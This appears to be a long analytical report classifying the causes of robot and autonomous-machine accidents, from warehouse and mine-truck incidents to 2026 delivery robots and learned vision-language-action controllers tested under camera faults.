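Korean accidents follow a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues found that 46 per cent happened during operation, typically when someone was doing a non-routine job such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Another 43 per cent happened during maintenance, and the rest during installation or preparation. They attributed 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour. In 148 of these, a worker had entered or reached into a dangerous place, and in 13 someone else had operated the robot.

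They attributed the other 132 accidents to unsafe conditions. Even if all of these were faulty execution, they would make up only 36 per cent of the total, and the true share is probably well below that. The 132 include 29 accidents classed as "troubleshooting" and 35 classed as "maloperation", which covers both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions. Nobody can count the cases of faulty execution from figures grouped this way.

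"Unsafe behaviour" is also a questionable label, since Lee and colleagues themselves trace much of the behaviour to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. Once an investigator has established that a worker climbed over a barrier, the accident seems explained, and there is less reason to check whether the robot moved correctly. The injury itself doesn't reveal whether the arm was following its program. Some departures from commands may therefore be recorded as workers' mistakes, though nobody knows how many.

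The Ohio claims at least make it possible to rule some cases out. In 202 of the 1,076 claims, the robot had no power, so its controller can't have chosen a movement or carried one out wrongly. Nearly a third of all claims came from overexertion or falls, slips and trips. Someone who strains their back lifting parts into a robot's loading station, for example, has a robot-related injury that provides no evidence about the robot's decisions.

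It is much harder to say how many of the remaining claims involved a robot with any real freedom to choose its actions. Suresh and colleagues classified 34 claims, or 3.2 per cent, as involving "autonomous/automatic" robots. They could not classify another 227, so the share could be as high as 24 per cent. The category is also broad. Their example is an automated guided vehicle whose wheel ran over the hand of an employee reaching underneath for a safety switch. Such a vehicle may follow a fixed line without making any choices.

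### Sorting individual cases

Accident investigations give more detail than the statistics, but often too little to classify the accidents with confidence. Robert Williams, who died at a car plant in 1979, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident in the United States. According to Layne's short account, an arm that retrieved parts struck him and kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. The arm seems to have been doing its normal task with no means of detecting a person, which would make this a mistimed command.

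Five years later, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off its power. The back of the robot pinned him against a fixed pole. CDC (1985), the US public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, reported that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole. This too looks like a mistimed command, but whatever the robot's program, it could not have pinned him there without the pole. CDC described the death as the first documented robot fatality in the country, so NIOSH evidently had no record of Williams's death, even though it should have been hard to miss.

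Layne summarises three later investigations. In one, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim. In another, a moulding machine started its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In the third, a laser-guided forklift restarted as a worker was removing debris from it. All three machines still had power, and nobody had locked them out by securing the power switch so that no one could turn it back on.

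The light-sensor accident counts as a mistimed command, even though no person meant to give one and, in everyday language, the platform did something nobody had told it to do. Its makers had built it to treat a signal from the sensor as an instruction to move, and it moved when it received that signal. The fault lies in a design that let a stray arm or leg trigger the signal.

The forklift worked as intended if it was designed to resume moving once the worker removed the obstacle, but this was faulty execution if it should have waited for someone to press a button. Washington State issued safety recommendations for laser-guided forklifts and demolition robots in 2019, after an accident with each type, one of them fatal (Claims Journal, 2019).

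### Goseong and Dundee

A death in Goseong, South Korea, in September 2026 is easier to classify, although the published accounts disagree. According to the police account in 서울신문's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져* (2026), a packing robot had stopped at a food factory, and two workers went underneath to inspect it. One came out and restarted the robot, wrongly believing that his colleague had also come out. It crushed the colleague, a man in his forties, against the floor. He died in hospital four days later.

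The factory belongs to an affiliate of the food company Ottogi, whose account differs. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports that workers testing a machine that stacks products on pallets stopped it, dealt with a problem and were told to leave the area. Whoever restarted the machine did not notice that one man, a contractor's employee, was still inside tidying products on a pallet.

In both versions, a person gave a valid start command and the machine started, so the command was mistimed. The versions raise different questions about responsibility. If one colleague acted on a mistaken belief, it matters why he could restart the machine without seeing the space beneath it, whereas if the company had cleared a whole crew from the area, it matters why nobody counted them. Police and the labour ministry were still investigating the sequence of events and possible breaches of safety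 law when the reports appeared at the end of September.

It is not yet clear whether a machine acted outside its commands in the death of Ronald Adams Sr. at the Stellantis engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. In April 2025 a mechanical arm pinned Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, against a conveyor, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Stellantis worker crushed to death at Dundee, Michigan engine plant* (2025). The outlet campaigns on behalf of workers, but it quotes the county sheriff's office, which confirmed that a machine had seriously injured a man on the assembly line.

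The explanations for how the arm could reach Adams are allegations. ClubAlfa, a car news site, reports that court filings describe a safety mechanism meant to keep dangerous machinery unpowered as "electronically bypassed". A later article by World Socialist Web Site (2025) cites several workers who said that people at the plant routinely defeated interlocks, the devices that cut the power when someone opens a maintenance door. The workers said people unscrewed an interlock and left it engaged so that the power stayed on with the door open. They also said that management quietly asked for interlock keys back "without penalty" the day after Adams died, which they took as an admission that the practice was common. Michigan's safety agency had not finished its investigation when *Family Sues Stellantis after Death of Worker at Jeep Plant*, an article about a different death at the company, appeared.

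Even if a court accepts that someone bypassed the mechanism, this would explain only why Adams was within reach of a powered machine, not why the arm moved. If the arm was running its normal cycle, or a colleague had started it, his death resulted from a mistimed command. If it moved without a command, the cause was faulty execution, and the bypass removed the protection that should have made the fault harmless. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the controller's record of commands and movements from that night. If the workers' claims are true, bypassing had also become routine, which is dangerous whether or not a movement is commanded.

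### Injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Robots can affect injury rates without hitting anyone. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes a study in the labour relations journal *ILR Review* that compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers and found clear differences in opinion between the two kinds of site.

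Whether total injuries rise or fall depends on how common each kind was to begin with. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries a year, of which 20 are severe. A robotic warehouse of the same size would then have 12 severe injuries and about 142 non-severe ones, or about 154 in all. The total would fall only if severe injuries had been almost twice as common as non-severe ones, which seems very unlikely. However, workers may well be better off with eight fewer severe injuries even if they have 62 more non-severe ones, depending on which injuries count as severe.

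The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when Amazon has the most orders, which suggests that the pace of work is an important cause. Robots that bring shelves to workers save them a lot of walking, but they also let the company expect more picks per hour from someone who stands in one place and repeats the same movements. More robot traffic at busy times could also cause more collisions. The 77 per cent figure combines the effects of the robots themselves with the effects of how the company uses the time they save, so it can't be used to measure robots departing from their commands.

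Earlier claims about Amazon differ on whether its robotic sites have higher injury rates. According to a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, cited by the labour law blog OnLabor, Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54 per cent above the rate at its other sites. Amazon, using its own data for 2022, states that robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries and lost-time injuries. The two claims cover different years and may count different injuries, so both could be accurate. Both organisations also have an interest in the answer. The *ILR Review* study is more useful than either because it separates severe from non-severe injuries, which moved in opposite directions.

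### What goes unrecorded

The injury records contain the least information about the robots with the most freedom to choose their actions. The most recent of the datasets above ends in 2022, the census of deaths ends in 2017, and Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots. These robots repeat a fixed program inside a cage, so they have few opportunities to make an unforeseen choice. Mistimed commands therefore predominate in these years partly because of which machines were in use, and there is little reason to expect the same proportions from robots that navigate freely or use learned controllers.

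None of the four studies counts injuries by whether the robot had a learned controller, and in most cases the researchers could not have found out. The Ohio descriptions are only one to three sentences long. Reviewers could not tell whether the robot had been in a cage for 55 per cent of the claims, or whether it had power for a third. A search of these records for deaths caused by learned controllers would find none, but that result would not show how dangerous such controllers are.

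The reports also cover only events that injured someone. They omit near misses, such as a robot taking a wrong turn and stopping just short of someone's leg, although a safety engineer could learn as much from a near miss as from an injury. Events that only damage goods are left out too. When robots collided and started a fire at an Ocado grocery warehouse in 2021, for instance, the collision would have qualified for an injury database only if it had hurt an employee. Companies often log such events but have little reason to publish the logs.

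Databases of AI incidents cover machine misbehaviour whether or not it injures anyone, but they draw largely on news reports, which creates other problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, includes a December 2018 accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. An automated machine punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The study classifies this as a lack of robustness, meaning that an AI system failed to perform reliably, and lists the machine's maker as unknown.

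The quoted reports do not establish that the machine made a mistake or that it used a learned controller. The machine may have gripped the can too hard, or the can may have fallen off a shelf into its path while it was moving correctly. Anyone who counts such entries to measure how often AI goes wrong in warehouses will include accidents of unknown cause because a journalist wrote "robot".

News coverage also distorts the numbers. A striking video can produce dozens of articles over several weeks, and a tracker that groups them automatically may count a late article as a new event. The OECD's AI incident monitor appears to list a single 2025 test of a Unitree H1 humanoid robot more than once. A forklift accident that breaks someone's foot may get no coverage. These databases are useful for finding cases to investigate, but rates calculated from them would be unreliable.

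Better reporting forms would solve part of the problem. NIOSH has complained about the lack of standard codes for robot injuries, and Layne reports that the US statistics bureau is considering adding some. Sanders and colleagues want more structured and detailed descriptions, while Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. For a machine whose behaviour changes with each update, the form would also need the software version, the last command the robot received and the movement it made in response. Investigators could then distinguish a mistimed command from faulty execution in most cases, including many in which the worker had climbed over a barrier.

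## Why do programmed machines do things nobody intended?

A rule-following machine may do something none of its programmers intended, even though they can read every rule in it. Rules that work for one machine can conflict when forty share a floor. The rules also depend on maps, sensor readings and messages, any of which may be wrong or out of date.

Much of the best evidence on causes comes from open-pit mines, where driverless haul trucks follow set routes under central control, much like line-guided robots. Warehouse companies seldom publish the reasons for a collision, but Western Australia's mine safety regulator publishes short incident summaries. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 of these summaries, covering incidents with driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. It also cites an analysis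 of BHP's Jimblebar mine, where haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. The summaries are a good guide to causes, but they are not evidence that driverless trucks are more dangerous than those driven by people.

### Conflicting orders

Fleet control can keep robots apart by reserving floor space. Before it sends robot A across a junction, it checks that no other robot has reserved the junction, then reserves it until A has left. If that check goes wrong, A and robot B may both receive an order to cross. Each order is valid by itself, because the robot can drive the route and the order contains nothing about the other robot, but the two orders together are dangerous.

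This may be what happened at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots drive on a grid above stacks of containers. On 16 July 2021 three robots collided and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff had left before the fire crews arrived, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records 15 engines, around 100 firefighters and no reported injuries. Ocado put the damage at less than 1 per cent of the grid and had the site running again two days later.

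The company did not explain why the robots collided. Eleven days after the fire, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. Conflicting orders could have caused the collision, but so could a broken wheel that stopped one robot on a square the others were allowed to cross. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to compare the squares reserved for each robot with the squares it occupied.

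Of three fires at warehouses using Ocado's system, only the one at Erith involved robots colliding. An earlier and much larger fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse is often mentioned alongside it, but no robot there moved in a way it shouldn't have. That fire began in February 2019 when an electrical fault in a battery charger set light to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, which gives the findings of the fire service and insurers as Ocado relayed them. Staff then made matters worse. A fire authority report found that they waited an hour before calling the emergency services and turned off the sprinklers, as BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* describes. The third fire began in waste packaging, according to Robotics 24/7's *Warehouse automation companies address fire-risk concerns* (2025).

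A 2014 collision at a Western Australian mine is a better-documented example of conflicting movements. The control room directed a driverless truck to turn right and drive a loop to line up under an excavator. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the turn-off and loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the turn-off on the ground. A water cart with a human driver was coming the other way. The driver had a screen showing the truck's assigned path but was not fully aware of that path, and swerved too late. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

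The regulator blamed poor management of changes to the roads in the control system, among other causes. Central control can only resolve conflicts between vehicles it directs, and the water cart's driver was choosing the route. The most common problem in the 53 summaries was a vehicle with a human driver entering a driverless truck's path. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 18 such incidents, seven of which ended in a collision.

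### A wrong picture of the world

A controller can follow its rules correctly and still go wrong because its information is false. If a robot's estimate of its position is 0.3 m too far to the left, the robot will drive 0.3 m too far to the right, while its log shows it exactly on its planned path.

Errors in maps and boundaries cause similar trouble. In May 2018, somebody at a Western Australian mine updated the digital boundary for a driverless drilling rig so that it could move to another area, but the new boundary was incorrect. The rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. After workers called the control room, it stopped about 15 metres from a drill with a human operator. The workers treated the cones as the limit, but the rig's software used only the digital boundary, which the rig had not crossed.

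Information can also be missing altogether. Ten of the summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed describe trucks losing grip on wet roads. In one, from July 2017, an empty truck was coming down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide. It braked to 9 km/h and kept to its lane, then drifted off its path. Leaving the path triggered harder braking, and the truck slid into a bank of earth. The initial investigation found too much water on the ramp, and engineers who analysed the truck's data concluded that the truck had "operated as designed". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is always the best response to a slide. That seems right, since locked wheels steer badly. In two other cases a truck lost control after rain and hit another driverless truck.

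At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator that had entered its path and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways. According to the NSW Resources Regulator, the bulldozer stopped after five seconds, when its control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The rule that stopped it worked, but it was designed to respond to loss of traction rather than collisions. The excavator's operator needed help to get out of the damaged machine.

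Some objects have no suitable category in a machine's rules. A picking system that has data only on the size and weight of its goods would handle a pressurised can the same way as a tin of soup. This might explain the 2018 bear-repellent accident at Amazon's warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, but the published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm it.

The first explanation was that the can of bear repellent had fallen off a shelf, according to Government Technology's *Question of the Day* (2018). A township spokesman later told ABC News that the official investigation had found that "an automated machine accidentally punctured" the nine-ounce can, Good Morning America reported. ITPro noted that "automated machine" could mean anything from an old-fashioned conveyor belt to a robotic arm, and Amazon declined to say how the can was damaged, according to Fox Business' *Amazon bear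 repellent accident this week wasn’t its first*. Besides the workers who went to hospital, another 30 needed treatment on site. Associated Press' *U.S. reviewing robot accident that injured Amazon workers* (2018) reports that federal safety officials opened a review that could take six months. None of these accounts describes the command the machine was carrying out, so the command could have been mistimed or the machine could have executed it incorrectly.

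### The delivery robots of 2026

Public streets contain many more things that a robot's designers may not have planned for. On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were dealing with a possible weapons incident when Dot, a delivery robot owned by the food delivery company DoorDash, drove into the scene. Officers told it to turn back, but it did not, and DoorDash had to send a technician, who took it away in a truck, according to Geo News (2026). La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí!* reported that police set off a stun grenade at the window of a house while the robot stood there.

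DoorDash replied that the robot had behaved as intended: "Dot stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene." It also told The Independent that it was still investigating. Stopping is a sensible default for a robot that meets an obstruction on a pavement or cycle lane, since it gives people time to get past, but a robot that stops inside a police cordon stays where officers don't want it. DoorDash did not explain in its reply why the robot drove into the cordon.

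The robot in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) could have "refused to leave", as the headline puts it, only if it had received the order, and nothing in the reports suggests that its command set included shouted instructions from police. On the published facts, driving in was probably an unforeseen choice. The robot was free to follow its route, the route led through the cordon, and nobody seems to have given it a rule about cordons. If DoorDash's engineers did foresee this and decided that stopping was good enough, the behaviour was a poor design decision rather than a departure from what they intended.

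DoorDash had earlier incidents to learn from. La Nación reports that a delivery robot crossed into a marked crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022, and that two robots from another company, Serve Robotics, drove into a police incident earlier in 2026. Better recognition of police tape would help, but tape comes in many forms and officers sometimes use none. It would probably be more reliable to give police a phone line they can call to have an operator close the street to all the company's robots.

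Reports of other accidents with delivery robots in 2026 contain even less about causes. In Chicago and in Valence, robots hit bus shelters and shattered the glass. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* attributes this to failures in the robots' navigation, but a language model generated that summary from news coverage, not from an investigation. Laser scanners are known to have difficulty with clear glass because much of the light passes through it and reflects off whatever is behind. A robot that relied on such a scanner might register a shelter as open pavement. The robots could also have detected the glass and failed to brake.

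An Arizona State University employee alleges in a lawsuit that a food delivery robot unexpectedly backed into her on campus and caused "severe and permanent injuries" (Weiss, 2026, *Delivery robot disaster*). The command was mistimed if the robot was reversing as instructed and did not detect her, but the fault was in execution if it should have been driving forwards. A court may eventually obtain the robot's logs, which would settle the question.

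### Late and lost messages

Information can also go out of date before it arrives. A short delay hardly matters at walking pace, but Ocado's robots travel at up to 4 m/s, according to IFSEC Global.

Suppose two robots approach a crossing at right angles, each at 4 m/s. When both are 3 m away, fleet control predicts a collision and sends both a stop command. If they slow down by 4 m/s every second, each needs 2 m to brake, so they stop 1 m short of the crossing.

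Now suppose the messages arrive 200 milliseconds late. Each robot covers another 0.8 m at full speed before it starts braking, so it stops only 0.2 m short of the crossing. A delay of 250 milliseconds uses up the whole metre. At 300 milliseconds, both robots end up 0.2 m inside the crossing, and if they are as wide as their lanes, their corners hit.

Small errors of different kinds add up in the same way. If each robot is also 0.3 m further forward than its position estimate shows, a delay of 200 milliseconds is enough to put both robots 0.1 m inside the crossing. Neither error alone would use up the metre, so an engineer who tested the network and the position sensors separately would have passed both. Driving more slowly helps a great deal because it shortens both the braking distance and the distance travelled during the delay. At 2 m/s, with the same delay and position error, the robots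 would stop 1.8 m short of the crossing.

The delay is dangerous here because the robots keep moving until they receive a stop message. Under VDA 5050, by contrast, a robot waits at the end of its released route, before the crossing, if a message is late.

Driverless mine trucks also stop when they lose communications. The accidents in the mine records tend to happen once the connection returns. In August 2023, communications failed at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland while a driverless truck was waiting beside an excavator. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket and climbed out. The operator was returning to the cab when the connection came back and the truck started reversing towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the excavator's arm out of the way in time and the truck hit it, but the operator was unhurt. In its *Incident periodical* (2023), the Queensland Coal Mines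 Inspectorate asks mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart, and whether the control room must first contact the people nearby.

The chief inspector said the accident involved no equipment defects, while a union safety representative called it "a failure in safety systems", according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. The two views are closer than they seem, because a system with no faulty parts can still lack a rule that keeps trucks still while someone is on foot beside them. Adding such a rule means redesigning the system rather than repairing a part.

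Two driverless trucks collided in similar circumstances in February 2019 at Christmas Creek, Fortescue's iron ore mine in Western Australia. The official summary states only that one truck reversed into another that was parked. The network fault is mentioned in press reports. According to an account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the truck stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When coverage returned, its laser sensor detected the parked truck and it stayed still, but then it reversed into it.

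Fortescue's chief executive denied any failure of the autonomous haulage system, according to *Not so autonomous*, a news report from that week. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues are sceptical and conclude that communications seem to have failed in some way. The denial may depend on whether the company counts the wi-fi network as part of the system. A loss of signal explains why the truck stopped, but not why it moved again after detecting an obstacle.

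### Modes and restarts

A machine with several modes can respond differently to the same situation, and people nearby may not know which mode it is in. In June 2014, a worker calibrating a driverless truck apparently switched it to manual by accident. Fifteen seconds later, the truck ran up an earth bank beside the road.

A near miss in Western Australia in December 2019 shows how confusion over modes can put people in danger. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, two driverless trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage broke down. The control room assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart by themselves, so it sent two operators to drive them away.

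Neither truck had lost its connection, but other vehicles nearby had, and the control system had drawn a protective zone around each of them that the trucks could not enter. The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary stop that ends when the reason for it disappears. Suspending them would have made them safe to approach, but they had not been suspended. When staff switched off the last disconnected vehicle, its protective zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command just as the operators were about to board. Each truck sounded its horn twice before moving. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

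A light on each truck indicated its mode, but neither operator noticed it. DMIRS also suggests that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger. The trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard, so safety depended entirely on people understanding the trucks' modes. A rule that any truck stays stopped until someone beside it releases it would have prevented this near miss, and probably the collision at Goonyella too. But someone would have to drive out to every stopped truck, which is expensive on a large site and brings people closer to the machines more often.

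A machine can also carry out an old command after a restart. On 6 April 2022 a self-driving lorry belonging to TuSimple was travelling on a motorway near Tucson, Arizona, when the two people in the cab tried to engage the automated driving system before its computer had finished starting up. The lorry swerved left and scraped a concrete barrier before the safety driver regained control. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) relays the Wall Street Journal's description of an internal report, which found that the lorry had carried out a left-turn command two and a half minutes old. A lorry at 65 mph travels more than 4 km in that time.

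TuSimple called this human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued, more convincingly, that the system should not have let anyone engage it in that state, should have rejected any command more than a few hundredths of a second old, and should never have permitted such a sharp turn at that speed. Any of these checks could have stopped the swerve even after the crew's mistake. TuSimple itself added automatic checks afterwards. According to The Truckers Report, the company later announced that the federal regulator had closed the case without penalties, but the case concerned whether the company broke the rules, so its closure doesn't weaken the researchers' technical argument.

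The steering carried out the command it received, but this was faulty execution by the lorry as a whole, because nobody had commanded a left turn at that point on the road.

### Race conditions and other software defects

In a race condition, a program's result depends on which of two events happens first, although its programmer assumed that the order wouldn't matter or would always be the same. For example, fleet control may reserve a junction for one robot at a time. When robot A asks to cross, the program checks whether the junction is free and records the reservation a millisecond later. If robot B's request arrives within that millisecond, the program still finds the junction free and gives B permission too. Each line of code does what it should, but both robots now have valid orders to cross.

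Testing can easily miss this timing fault. Suppose two robots request the same junction within the same second ten times a day, and the fault occurs only when the requests fall within one millisecond of each other. The chance of that is about 0.2 per cent each time, so the fault would occur roughly once every 50 days. A two-week trial would have only about a one in four chance of producing it. Even if it did, engineers might not manage to repeat the fault, because the code they add to record what happens changes the timing. The usual remedy is to make the check and the reservation a single step that no other request can interrupt.

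No investigation of the collisions described here has confirmed a race condition. The closest case is an October 2018 collision between two trucks, discussed by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. A driverless truck had stopped on a ramp, and the mine had set up a single lane so that others could get past. A worker started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp manually. After a restart, the truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this. The worker also could not see another driverless truck coming up from behind, and pulled out in front of it.

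If the broadcast had begun before the worker pulled out, the second truck would have had earlier warning and might have stopped. The outcome depended on the order of two events, as in a race condition, except that one of them was a person's decision to drive. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues stress that every component worked as intended. They argue that looking for failed parts is not enough for systems like this, and recommend also analysing how people and machines interact.

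Ordinary software errors must cause some accidents too, but they are hard to find in public records. In October 2018 a driverless drilling rig hit a parked vehicle. The mine stopped the rest of its driverless fleet while it tested the hazard detection systems, but the incident summary does not explain why the rig failed to avoid the vehicle. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that mines have to test software updates at length before installing them, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. Accident investigators will also have trouble finding out what an update changed if the mine doesn't know.

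### How the cases sort

The table classifies each case with respect to the machine that moved. "Established" means an official investigation or incident summary gives the cause.

| Case | Kind | Status of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ocado, Erith, 2021 | Unclear | Collision confirmed by the company; reason for it not published |
| Ocado, Andover, 2019 | Not a departure | Investigators' finding, relayed by the company |
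| Truck and water cart, 2014 | Mistimed command | Established |
| Drilling rig past the cones, 2018 | Mistimed command (near miss) | Established |
| Truck on wet ramp, 2017 | Faulty execution | Established, from an initial investigation |
| Bulldozer and excavator, 2019 | Mistimed command | Established |
| Amazon, Robbinsville, 2018 | Unclear | Puncture by a machine confirmed; reason for it not published |
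| DoorDash's Dot, 2026 | Probably unforeseen choice | Company claims intended behaviour |
| Bus shelters, 2026 | Unclear | No investigation published |
| Arizona State University, 2026 | Unclear | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| Goonyella, 2023 | Mistimed command | Established |
| Christmas Creek, 2019 | Unclear | Network fault reported by the press; company denies a system failure |
| Truck switched to manual, 2014 | Mistimed command | Apparent cause in official summary |
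| Two trucks being boarded, 2019 | Mistimed command (near miss) | Established |
| TuSimple, 2022 | Faulty execution | Company claims human error; outside researchers disagree |
| Truck restarted on ramp, 2018 | Mistimed command | Established |
| Drilling rig and parked vehicle, 2018 | Unclear | Not published |

Mistimed commands account for most of the cases with an established cause, and probably for most of the deaths during maintenance. But these cases are not a random sample, because some causes are easier to establish than others. An investigator can reconstruct a badly planned restart from radio calls and witness statements, but may need the manufacturer's code to find a software fault. Some of the unclear cases may therefore be faulty execution that nobody outside the manufacturer could trace.

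None of the cases is clearly an unauthorised action. The drilling rig comes closest, since it entered an area that people on the ground had closed to it, but somebody had given it permission by mistake. The machines could not obtain further permissions for themselves. They could exceed their limits only if they malfunctioned or if a person or another program changed the limits.

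## Why do robots with learned controllers do things nobody commanded?

A training program produces a learned controller by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the robot's movements match recorded examples or earn a high score. The controller usually works in situations like those in training, but it also produces movements in unfamiliar situations, and its makers may not be able to predict them. Because nobody writes the rules the controller follows, an investigator cannot read through them after an accident to find the one responsible.

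### From pictures and words to motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motions. Suppose an arm at a packing table receives the instruction "put the carton on the conveyor". The software splits each camera image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, then converts both into lists of numbers. A large neural network, first trained on pictures and text from the internet, calculates an action from these lists. For a typical arm, the action is seven numbers: three for how far to move the hand, three for how far to turn it and one for the gripper. An ordinary motion controller then drives the joints.

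Some models calculate one small movement per image. Others calculate a run of movements, called a chunk, and carry out part of it before processing another image. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds at ten movements per second. OpenVLA calculated a new movement every tenth of a second. π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, calculated 50 movements at a time and carried out ten, which took one second, before processing the next image. A robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers half a metre in that second, and if someone reaches into its path, the learned controller cannot respond until the second is over.

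Larger systems divide the work between networks running at different speeds. The Californian company Figure AI uses a system called Helix in its humanoid robots. According to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026), one network interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and another turns the result into joint commands 200 times a second. The Decoder reports that the version introduced in January 2026 adds a third network for balance, which runs 1,000 times a second.

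Developers train such networks mainly by imitation. People steer the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and the commands, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's output for each image is close to the person's command. The first version of Helix used about 500 hours of such recordings. Figure later trained a parcel-handling controller on only eight carefully selected hours, and added a setting that lets the robot work faster than the people who trained it. At the higher speed, a soft bag swings and slips in ways the recordings may not contain.

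In reinforcement learning, the robot practises by trial and error, usually in simulation, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, known as the reward. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance network that combines reinforcement learning in simulation with training on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which, unlike the network, an engineer could have read.

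### What is in use

Most industrial robots still don't use learned controllers, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Figure made the best-known public attempt to show a learned controller doing warehouse work when it livestreamed its humanoids sorting parcels, starting on 13 May 2026. Each robot had to find a parcel's barcode, pick up the parcel and place it barcode-down on a conveyor. According to the Bulgarian business site Money.bg, the robots handled 230 parcels in the first ten minutes, or one every 2.6 seconds, compared with about three seconds for a person.

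Figure had planned to run the demonstration for eight hours but kept it going. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the robots had sorted more than 28,000 parcels after 24 hours, and that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, claimed "zero failures". Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the company's total as roughly 249,560 parcels after 200 hours.

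Adcock was probably counting stoppages when he reported "zero failures", since not every parcel ended up the right way round. Money.bg reports that a robot let a wrongly turned carton pass early in the stream, and OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, mentions occasional pauses for errors. If one parcel in 1,000 had gone through the wrong way round, the robots would have made about 250 such errors in 200 hours without stopping.

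The setting also limits what customers can conclude. The robots worked at Figure's own headquarters in San Jose, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, so the company controlled the parcels, the lighting and who came near. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that such demonstrations fall well short of proving that the same robots can work reliably elsewhere. Still, 200 hours of live video is better evidence than an edited clip, because viewers could see the mistakes.

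### Inputs unlike those in training

A programmer can write a rule for a missing camera image, such as "stop", but a neural network has no such rule unless its developers train it for that case or add a separate check. Without either, if a glove covers the lens, the network processes the black image like any other and calculates a movement from it.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how badly camera faults can affect π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T. Most of the tests ran in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. One camera viewed the whole scene and another was mounted on the arm's wrist. The researchers either blacked out one camera's picture or froze it, so that the model kept receiving the same image, and they ran each condition 450 times.

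Both models had high success rates with working cameras. When the scene camera went black, success fell to 28.9 per cent for π0.5 and 51.6 per cent for GR00T. When the wrist camera went black, it fell to about 13 per cent or less for both. Freezing a camera's image reduced success further, to at most 9.3 per cent for the scene camera and 3.6 per cent for the wrist camera.

For the people standing nearby, it matters more what the arm does while it is failing. These figures for π0.5 come from a subset of the tests, with the wrist camera failing at the start of the run:

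| Share of runs in which the arm | Cameras working | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| pressed with over 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

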